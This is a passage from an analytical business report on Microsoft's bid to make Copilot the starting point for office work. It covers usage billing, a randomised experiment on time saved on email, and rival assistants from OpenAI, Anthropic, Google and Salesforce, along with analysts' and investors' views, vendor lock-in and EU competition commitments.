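An employer can still buy Copilot despite these preferences, and Copilot users can often choose a Claude model without leaving the app. But the preferences matter at the next renewal, because if staff with a Copilot licence keep asking for a second assistant, the finance department will eventually question paying for both.

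### Partners, administrators and the usage charges

Few independent customers had responded publicly to the "OS for work" claim by early December. Most of those who had were IT partners, and they were more interested in discussing other topics than the new Copilot. In an interview included in Millward's report from Ignite, Kevin Rogers of Trace3, a large American partner, said that customers were asking for help assessing the AI features of data platforms such as Microsoft Fabric. Wayne Roye, who runs the New York partner Troinet, told Millward that he saw more value in building systems that solve a repeated problem than in customising agents for each organisation. He wanted "the same outcomes" every time and to be able to measure them.

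Neither man rejected Nadella's idea, but Roye's preference for predictable, repeatable results is hard to reconcile with Autopilot, whose appeal is that it decides for itself what to do.

Administrators have mostly reacted to practical matters. Office Watch's complaints about unannounced changes and Heil's warning about unapproved charges are typical. Microsoft twice postponed automatic usage billing because partners objected. The postponements are better evidence of customers' unease than any survey, because Microsoft accepted the delay and probably lost some revenue.

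Nadella told investors in October that the number of Copilot customers using credits had grown by more than 75 per cent in a quarter. Microsoft had introduced usage billing for Cowork only in the summer, so fast early growth was to be expected. Hood said that usage charges were adding to Microsoft's revenue per seat, but that the increase came mainly from GitHub Copilot.

Microsoft has added such charges to two other products, with different results. At GitHub, the use of credits for agents more than doubled after the change. In Dynamics 365, Hood reported in April that renewals had been weaker as customers worked out how to divide their spending between seats and usage. Office customers may respond more like Dynamics customers, at least at first. Nadella and Hood both expect them to take longer to adapt than programmers, who Nadella says are used to paying for what they use. Both say that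 customers need to learn when the licence is enough and when extra credits are worth buying. Nadella said he didn't want customers to "overbuy one thing", which is sensible, since customers who feel tricked by their first bill are likely to set the lowest limit they can.

### A randomised experiment on time saved

The best evidence on what Copilot does for its users comes from a six-month field experiment during its first year on sale. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, gave half of 6,000 office workers access to Copilot inside the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. Later versions of the paper cover 7,137 workers at 66 firms. The researchers compared the two groups using the software's activity records, so the results don't depend on workers' guesses about how much time they saved.

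Random assignment matters because employees who choose Copilot differ from those who don't. They might already be more organised and spend less time on email, and a company that compared the two groups could wrongly credit Copilot for the difference.

The paper compares everyone who was offered Copilot, whether or not they used it, with everyone who wasn't. It also estimates the effect on people who did use it. The table shows how much less time each group spent on email per week, as reported in successive versions of the paper. The middle row is based on the summary by Empirical Economics of AI, a website about such research, and the last is based on Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*.

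| Version | Everyone offered Copilot | People who used it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 1.4 hours | 3 hours (25%) |
| Later in 2025 | 1.3 hours | 3.6 hours (31%), for those who used it in more than half the weeks |
| 2026 | 1.4 hours (12%) | About 2 hours (17%), for the 80% who used it in the second half of the trial |

The result for the whole group hardly changed, but the estimate for users changed a lot, mostly because it depends on who counts as a user. An average saving of 1.4 hours across the whole group comes to 1.75 hours per user if 80 per cent of people produced the saving, and 3.5 hours if only 40 per cent did. The whole-group average is the better figure for a company about to buy licences for all its staff, because it will also pay for people who never open Copilot.

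*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a related Microsoft study of more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms, found that users finished documents 12 per cent faster and spent half an hour less a week reading email. The email figure covers only reading, not all the time people spend on email. Nearly 40 per cent of those with access used Copilot regularly, so counting seats would overstate regular use.

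Three of the four researchers on the Dillon paper work at Microsoft Research, so an outside replication would be useful. However, the design leaves little room for researcher bias, and the paper reports some results that don't help Microsoft market Copilot. Time in meetings didn't change significantly. The 2026 version also found no clear changes in how many tasks people did or what kind of work they took on, although users did work less outside regular hours.

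Dillon and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that an employee can handle her inbox differently on her own but can't shorten a meeting unless the others agree. Workspaces depend on a whole team changing how it plans its work, and the experiment suggests that such changes will come more slowly than personal ones, even with a better product.

Nadella told investors that Copilot had saved staff in NHS England's trial an average of 43 minutes a day, or about three and a half hours over a five-day week. That is much more than the 1.4 hours, which covers only email, but the trial may have counted savings on every kind of task. Nadella didn't explain how the trial measured the time or whether it had a comparison group, so the 1.4-hour figure is safer to use in a budget.

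On that figure, the licence looks like good value. If an employee's time costs $40 an hour, saving 45 minutes a month covers the $30 fee. Employees in the experiment spent roughly six hours a month less on email, so the firm would need to gain from only about an eighth of that time to break even. Some of the six hours may have gone on using Copilot itself, and employees may have used others to go home earlier, a benefit that doesn't appear in the accounts.

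The experiment tested a much earlier Copilot, before Cowork, Autopilot and the merged app existed. Today's models are far more capable, so the savings may well be larger now. But that Copilot worked inside Outlook, Word and Teams, which people already used. The experiment therefore supports paying a flat fee for an assistant in familiar programs. It does not provide similar evidence for moving daily work into a new app or buying credits on top of the licence, which are the parts of the fifth premise that Nadella's pitch adds.

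## Rival assistants and analysts' judgements

A company that wants its staff to start work in an AI assistant could choose a product from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Salesforce instead of Copilot. Two of these four companies also supply the models inside Copilot. The sixth premise of Nadella's pitch is that no rival product becomes the usual starting point before Copilot does.

Microsoft's rivals released similar products first. Anthropic launched Claude Cowork five months before Copilot Cowork became generally available, and OpenAI merged its desktop apps about two months before Microsoft announced its own merged app. But people's habits, which are still forming, matter more than release dates.

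### ChatGPT and its Work mode

OpenAI's interest in office work predates its current products. An earlier PYMNTS article, *OpenAI Gives ChatGPT More Business Features*, quotes Saanya Ojha of the investment firm Bain Capital Ventures, who thought OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be "a surface you operate from" rather than a tool people switch to. Ojha noted that ChatGPT's transcription and research features already overlapped with Copilot's.

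ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched in the summer of 2026, goes much further. The agent can work for hours on a complex project and produce a finished Word or Excel file, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work*. ChatGPT Work builds on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, much as Copilot's Code builds on the technology of GitHub Copilot.

Users first connect the services where they already keep their work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for your most ambitious work* lists plugins for Teams, SharePoint, Slack, Google Drive, email, calendars and customer databases. Dana, the account manager, could connect Outlook, Teams and SharePoint, then ask for a renewal letter just as she did in Copilot.

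Work also has counterparts to the newest parts of Copilot. Scheduled Tasks lets a user have ChatGPT repeat a job on a timetable, respond to an event or watch for changes, the finance-news site CFOtech reports. Dana could use it for her monthly list of missed cleaning visits. Sites turns work into a dashboard, tracker or small web app, as Code does. OpenAI offered both features months before Autopilot began to reach even Microsoft's early-access customers, although Sites was still a public beta. Autopilot is more ambitious in that it has its own identity and keeps a role over time.

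OpenAI's merged app has had the same trouble as Microsoft's many redesigns. Thurrott reported that, at first, people who only wanted to chat found new Work and Codex tabs and had to search for their old conversations. OpenAI then put Chat and Work at the top and moved Codex into a menu. It also kept the old app. According to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*, a user may have both "ChatGPT" and "ChatGPT Classic" on one computer, and some new agent features may appear only in "ChatGPT".

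### Claude Cowork

Anthropic released Claude Cowork for Macs in January 2026 and for Windows in February. At launch it worked mainly on folders the user chose on their own computer, while Copilot Cowork ran in Microsoft's cloud from the start.

An agent on the desktop can work with whatever is on the machine, such as a folder of scanned invoices that nobody has uploaded. An agent in the cloud can keep working when the laptop is shut, and the IT department can more easily record what it does.

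VentureBeat's *Microsoft announces Copilot Cowork with help from Anthropic* reported that Microsoft built Copilot Cowork with Anthropic and that it sounded "suspiciously similar" to Claude Cowork. Anthropic has continued to add to its own version. Before the September launch, Mary Jo Foley, a journalist who has covered Microsoft for decades, wrote in *What's a consumer-focused outsider doing at the helm of Microsoft's AI push* that Anthropic was turning Claude into the same kind of single environment, without using the term "super app".

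### Google's Gemini and Salesforce's Slack

Among Microsoft's rivals, Google has the most similar position. Its Workspace bundle includes Gmail, a calendar, online storage, video meetings and programs for documents, spreadsheets and slides. Gemini, Google's assistant, appears inside all of them. Google also makes the Chrome browser and two operating systems, Android and ChromeOS, and it trains its own models, so it doesn't have to buy them from a competitor.

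In January 2025 Google began including Gemini in its standard business plans instead of selling it as an extra. It raised the price of the plans at the same time, but customers no longer had to decide which employees should get a licence. Microsoft gives its customers a limited Copilot for free and charges for the full one.

Gemini is most useful to organisations that already use Workspace. A company with 20 years of Outlook mail and Excel workbooks would have to move a great deal of it to Workspace before Gemini could draw on as much information about its work as Copilot can. Google's programs can open and edit Office files, but they can't run the Excel macros that many finance departments have written.

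Slack is built around conversation. Teams discuss their work there, and Salesforce's agents can answer questions and update customer records without anyone leaving the discussion. That suits sales and support staff much better than accountants, since Slack has no real equivalent of Excel.

Salesforce has also chosen to cooperate with Microsoft. Besides the Copilot plugin, which was in public preview in November, the companies' agreement lets Salesforce's data platform and Microsoft's Fabric read each other's data without copying it, Hinchcliffe reports. Salesforce can therefore keep its customers' records even if those customers start their day in Copilot, though it would lose some of the attention that Slack was supposed to attract.

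### How the products compare

The table compares the five products on the points that are most likely to decide a purchase.

| Product | Work data it can reach | Models | Office files | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Microsoft 365 through Work IQ, and other systems through connectors | OpenAI's, Anthropic's and some of Microsoft's own | Word, Excel and PowerPoint run inside the app | Agent 365, Entra and Purview, which also cover some outside agents |
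| ChatGPT | Microsoft 365, Google Drive, Slack, Salesforce and others through plugins | OpenAI's | Creates Word and Excel files; opens Microsoft 365 files in a built-in browser | Retention rules, message logs and controls on connected apps |
| Claude Cowork | Files on the user's computer and connected services | Anthropic's | Can operate Excel and PowerPoint | Settings in Anthropic's business plans |
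| Gemini for Workspace | Gmail, Google Drive, calendars and meetings | Google's | Google's editors open and edit them | Google Workspace's admin console |
| Slack | Slack conversations, Salesforce records and connected apps | Several companies' | People share them in Slack and edit them elsewhere | Slack's and Salesforce's own settings |

Copilot's lead is clearest on Office files. ChatGPT can produce a finished letter for Dana in Word format, but in Copilot the letter is a shared document from the start, so her colleague in legal can comment while she edits. The difference is small for a letter that one person writes and sends.

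Copilot's data advantage over ChatGPT is smaller than Microsoft's marketing suggests, because ChatGPT can read the same mailbox with an administrator's approval. Administrators could previously have ChatGPT keep a synchronised copy of a company's files. OpenAI retired those connectors on 16 October in favour of apps that read SharePoint, Teams and Google Drive in real time, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu release notes*. The change makes ChatGPT more dependent on Microsoft's servers and on the access Microsoft allows.

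Microsoft used to have a clear advantage in administration, but ChatGPT now has many of the controls that compliance departments ask for. For example, when an employee locks a chat behind a PIN, the employer's retention rules still apply to it and the messages still appear in the company's logs. Microsoft remains ahead for customers who already manage their staff in Entra, because their administrators can supervise agents with tools they know.

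Copilot also offers the widest choice of leading models among the general-purpose assistants. In his September letter to customers, Spataro rightly argued that models "trained differently" also "fail differently". If a Claude model misreads a contract, an OpenAI model is more likely to catch the error than another copy of Claude is. A company could get the same benefit by paying for both ChatGPT and Claude, but it would have to manage two contracts and two sets of controls.

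None of the rivals is better on every point, so a company could choose different products for different teams. This weakens the argument for being first. A PC normally runs one operating system at a time, and changing it means replacing programs and retraining staff, which is why Windows was so hard to displace. An assistant, by contrast, is often one of several open browser tabs. The surveys of workers found that many people use more than one AI tool, and Dana can still draft in Claude and finish in Word if her company has Copilot.

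The sixth premise could therefore fail even if no rival wins. If half of a company's employees start their work in Copilot, a quarter in ChatGPT and the rest in Outlook, other software companies will have to support all three products, and none of the three will have the power Windows had.

### OpenAI and Anthropic as suppliers

Microsoft depends on two of its main competitors for the models that do most of Copilot's work. Kahn explains that when a Copilot agent uses another company's model, Microsoft has to pay that company for the tokens. Anthropic therefore earns money whether an employee chooses a Claude model in Copilot or opens Claude directly.

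Microsoft has hedged against this. It holds 27 per cent of OpenAI and has committed to investing up to $5 billion in Anthropic, so it gains if either prospers. It also trains its own models, and Constantin reported that the new ones, led by MAI Code 2, were among the big launches at Ignite.

These measures protect Microsoft better as an investor than as the maker of Copilot. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other, but both have reason to give their own apps the best features first. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology also ends in 2032. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on models, told Kahn in May that catching up with the top laboratories would take two to three years. Until then, Copilot would suffer quickly if either supplier held back its newest model.

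Anthropic and OpenAI have good reasons to keep supplying Microsoft. Copilot gives Anthropic a way into large companies that might take years to approve a new vendor, and refusing to sell to Microsoft would give the business to OpenAI. The arrangement is stable as long as both laboratories want the revenue more than they want to weaken Copilot.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which supply models to Microsoft, are also moving into its part of the business. In February, OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform for companies that does many of the same jobs as Microsoft's tools for building and managing agents. Anthropic has a service called Claude Managed Agents. If the two companies can build good enough software around their own models, Microsoft will lose much of the advantage it is counting on.

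### Agility against bundling

Two investment analysts set out opposite views to Kahn in May, four months before Nadella first used the operating-system line.

Karl Keirstead of the Swiss bank UBS doubted that Microsoft could move fast enough. He said the company and other software makers faced "extraordinarily innovative new rivals" for the first time in more than a decade, and that nobody should expect a large, established company to change direction as quickly as OpenAI or Anthropic. More customers were telling him they saw Copilot's value, but he thought too few had bought it to satisfy Wall Street.

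Judson Althoff, Microsoft's commercial chief, replied that the two laboratories were "helping us run faster". Jacob Andreou pointed to Copilot Cowork and a consumer product called Copilot Tasks, which he said his teams had built in weeks.

Events since May partly support each side. Paid seats grew by half in the following quarter, and Microsoft had released the merged app by November. But Cowork followed Anthropic's product, and Code and Autopilot were still not on general sale at the start of December. Microsoft has shown that it can follow quickly, but Keirstead doubted whether it could keep up with companies that set the direction, and that question remains open.

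Tal Liani of Bank of America thought speed mattered less. He believed the AI companies were unlikely to build everything Microsoft sells, so Microsoft only had to avoid losing. He told Kahn that Copilot "may not be the best", but that a good enough product can still offer great value as part of a bundle.

This is a convincing account of why companies buy from Microsoft. A finance director who pays Microsoft for email, storage and security can add Copilot to the existing contract, and the security team has already approved the supplier. Spataro makes a similar appeal in his letter, describing Microsoft as "purposefully understated" and promising to place its engineers alongside customers' teams.

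Liani's argument does much less to support the operating-system claim. Employees still choose which app to open in the morning, even when their employer has chosen the bundle. Teams shows that a bundled product can become a habit, partly because people need it to join their colleagues' meetings. They have less need to share an assistant, at least until Workspaces or something like it catches on. A "good enough" Copilot could be a profitable product that people turn to after starting work in another app.

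Liani's case also assumes that the bundle is cheap for what it contains, even with Copilot's licence fee and usage charges. The app will probably remain free while the services behind it do not, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5*, a profile of Charles Lamanna.

### A defensive reading of the app

Journalists who follow Microsoft mostly treated September's app as a response to competition. The headline of *Microsoft unveils all-in-one Copilot app* (Bishop, 2026), on the Seattle news site GeekWire, described the app as "taking on Anthropic and OpenAI" in a push to boost adoption. *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'* (Foley, 2026) said the app, like similar ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, was meant to keep customers within a single environment.

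If Foley is right, calling Copilot an operating system describes a position Microsoft fears losing. For decades people reached their documents through Microsoft's programs. An employee who asks ChatGPT for a spreadsheet may never open Excel, even though the result is an Excel file. Putting Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside Copilot gives that employee a reason to ask Copilot instead.

Microsoft says instead that it wants to bring scattered tools together for the user's benefit. Both accounts can be true, since a single app can save Dana some switching and also make her less likely to try Claude. But a company that mainly wants to reduce clutter would welcome a competitor's agent in Home, while one that wants to stop customers from trying rivals would keep it out.

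Agents also give Microsoft a reason to care less about which assistant wins, since losing some employees' attention to ChatGPT would hurt it less than losing their mailboxes. Lamanna told GeekWire to expect "a massive surge of demand" on Microsoft 365's servers, because agents never stop working. Some of that demand will come from paid use of Work IQ by rivals' agents. He also named keeping Office and Microsoft 365, which he called "the crown jewels", reliable and secure as a priority.

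### Hinchcliffe on who controls a company's knowledge

Dion Hinchcliffe, chief research officer at the analyst firm Frontier Research, thinks Microsoft IQ, not the app, was the most important announcement at Ignite. His analysis for chief information officers concerns decisions about who controls a company's working knowledge and what the company should let agents do.

Nadella's idea of working knowledge includes more than files. A company's contract policy may be written down, but its lawyers also know which clause causes trouble in practice and when to call the general counsel. Most of this knowledge is in people's heads or scattered across old decisions. A company can use Microsoft IQ and Foundry to turn it into written guidance for agents, test the agents against real cases and use the results to improve them. Microsoft says the advertising group Publicis is already testing such guidance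 on client work.

Hinchcliffe sees real value in this because one improvement can help many agents. He also sees a benefit for Microsoft, which can let customers choose any model while the guidance, tests and records become "increasingly valuable to keep" where they are. A customer could then change models in a minute but still find it very hard to change platforms.

Microsoft answers that customers own what they build. Nadella made that one of his three commitments at Ignite, and Microsoft lets outside agents connect through the Model Context Protocol. Hinchcliffe accepts that the connections are useful but distinguishes them from portability. A connector lets another company's agent reach knowledge that stays with Microsoft, whereas portability would let the customer move that knowledge elsewhere and carry on working, with the agents' instructions, policies, tests and records of past actions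 intact.

If Dana's company left Copilot after two years, it could easily export her emails and Word files. It would also need her Autopilot's notes on which complaints were settled, the rule that refunds need approval, and the test cases that showed whether the agent was following that rule. Without these, a new agent would have to learn the job again and might offer a customer something Dana had already refused.

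Hinchcliffe therefore wants to see a working exit test. Before it commits, a company could run a small one by trying to move a single recurring job, with everything the agent needs, to another assistant. The result would be better evidence than any promise of ownership and would give the company an estimate of what leaving would cost.

On the second decision, he asks who will check an agent's work after the employee who set it up has closed the app. His main example is the Salesforce plugin. Copilot can combine a Teams conversation and an email thread with a live sales record, then change the record if the user allows it. Salesforce still decides which changes that user may make, but Microsoft controls the material that led to the change. If the new figure is wrong, the CIO will need evidence from both companies to find out why.

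Nadella accepted the general point on stage when he told companies to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", meaning that whoever provides the model shouldn't also decide what it may do. Copilot achieves this when Anthropic provides the model and the customer sets its limits in Agent 365. The separation is weaker when the model is Microsoft's own, because Microsoft then supplies the model, the work data and the tools for enforcing the limits.

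TechSpot's *Microsoft thinks it can make agentic AI work for the whole company* (2026), an opinion column published the day after the keynote, observes that most of the excitement about agents has concerned individual users. That helps to explain why Copilot can appeal to employers even when their employees prefer other assistants. Dana wants a good letter, while her CIO wants to know which agents exist, what they cost and who is responsible for them. Microsoft has worked harder than its rivals to answer the CIO's questions.

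### Investors' reaction

Microsoft's shares fell by 34 per cent between 28 October 2025 and 27 March 2026, even though its AI revenue was growing fast. Kahn connects the fall with a wider sell-off of software companies, which investors nicknamed the "SaaSpocalypse" (from SaaS, software as a service). Many feared that companies with capable AI agents would stop buying AI products from established software sellers, or perhaps any ready-made software. The release of Claude Cowork increased that fear.

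On the worst day, 29 January, Microsoft lost $357 billion in market value. Its quarterly results had come out the day before, so investors were also reacting to its cloud growth and heavy spending on data centres. The share price is therefore a poor measure of what they thought of Copilot.

Microsoft's share price is an even poorer guide to the reception of the Ignite pitch. AI-related shares were falling generally in November 2026, and Microsoft had suffered a worldwide outage the week before the keynote, so a fall in its price that month could reflect either. Investors had also already heard the operating-system line on the October earnings call.

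Investors' larger concern is whether Microsoft's spending will pay off. In May the company expected to spend about $190 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, more than three times what it spent in 2024. An app that people open every day and that charges for each long job would help justify that spending, so Nadella has a reason to describe Copilot in the most ambitious terms.

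### Depending on one supplier

*Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Redesign Raises the Bar for Embedded Enterprise AI*, from another analyst firm, Futurum, names lock-in as a question for Copilot's buyers, along with reliability and whether Copilot is different enough from its rivals. Lock-in is the difficulty of leaving a supplier, including the money, time and knowledge a customer would lose. Any product people get used to creates some lock-in, but it becomes a problem when the supplier can raise prices or let quality slip because customers can't easily leave.

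Spataro warned customers in September that "betting on one model, one lab, or one trend" was a risk they didn't have to take. The warning is sensible, but the same reasoning applies to relying on one platform. A company that follows his advice and puts everything in Copilot is protected if Anthropic falls behind OpenAI, but not if Microsoft changes its prices, retires a feature or has another bad outage.

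Customers briefly experienced this during the November outage, which sent the partners who look after their systems "scrambling" to keep clients in business, as Millward wrote. A rival assistant can't read an offline mailbox either, so real independence would require a copy of important work outside Microsoft 365 and a second assistant that staff already know how to use. For a small firm, that may cost more than the occasional lost day.

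Buying from one supplier also has advantages, because the customer has one contract, one set of permissions and one company to call when something breaks. A firm with five assistants has five places where a confidential file might leak. The sensible compromise for many customers is to use Copilot where it is clearly better, keep their instructions and test cases in ordinary files they can move, and avoid long contracts for features that are still in preview.

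Competition law also limits what Microsoft can do. In 2020 Slack complained to the European Commission that Microsoft was unfairly tying Teams to its Office bundles. In September 2025 the Commission accepted legally binding commitments from Microsoft to offer the bundles without Teams at a lower price, let competing tools work with certain Microsoft products and allow customers to move their data out of Teams.

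Those promises concern Teams and don't settle how Microsoft may sell Copilot, but the two products raise similar questions. Microsoft includes a limited Copilot in programs that most large companies already use, sells the full version in its E7 bundle and sets the price of Work IQ for outside agents. However, customers can still buy Microsoft 365 without a full Copilot licence, and more people use ChatGPT than Copilot at work, which makes it harder to argue that bundling has shut rivals out.

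The Teams case took five years from complaint to remedy. By then most companies had long since chosen their meeting software. If Copilot became the place where office work starts, a rival with a good complaint might have to wait just as long for a remedy.
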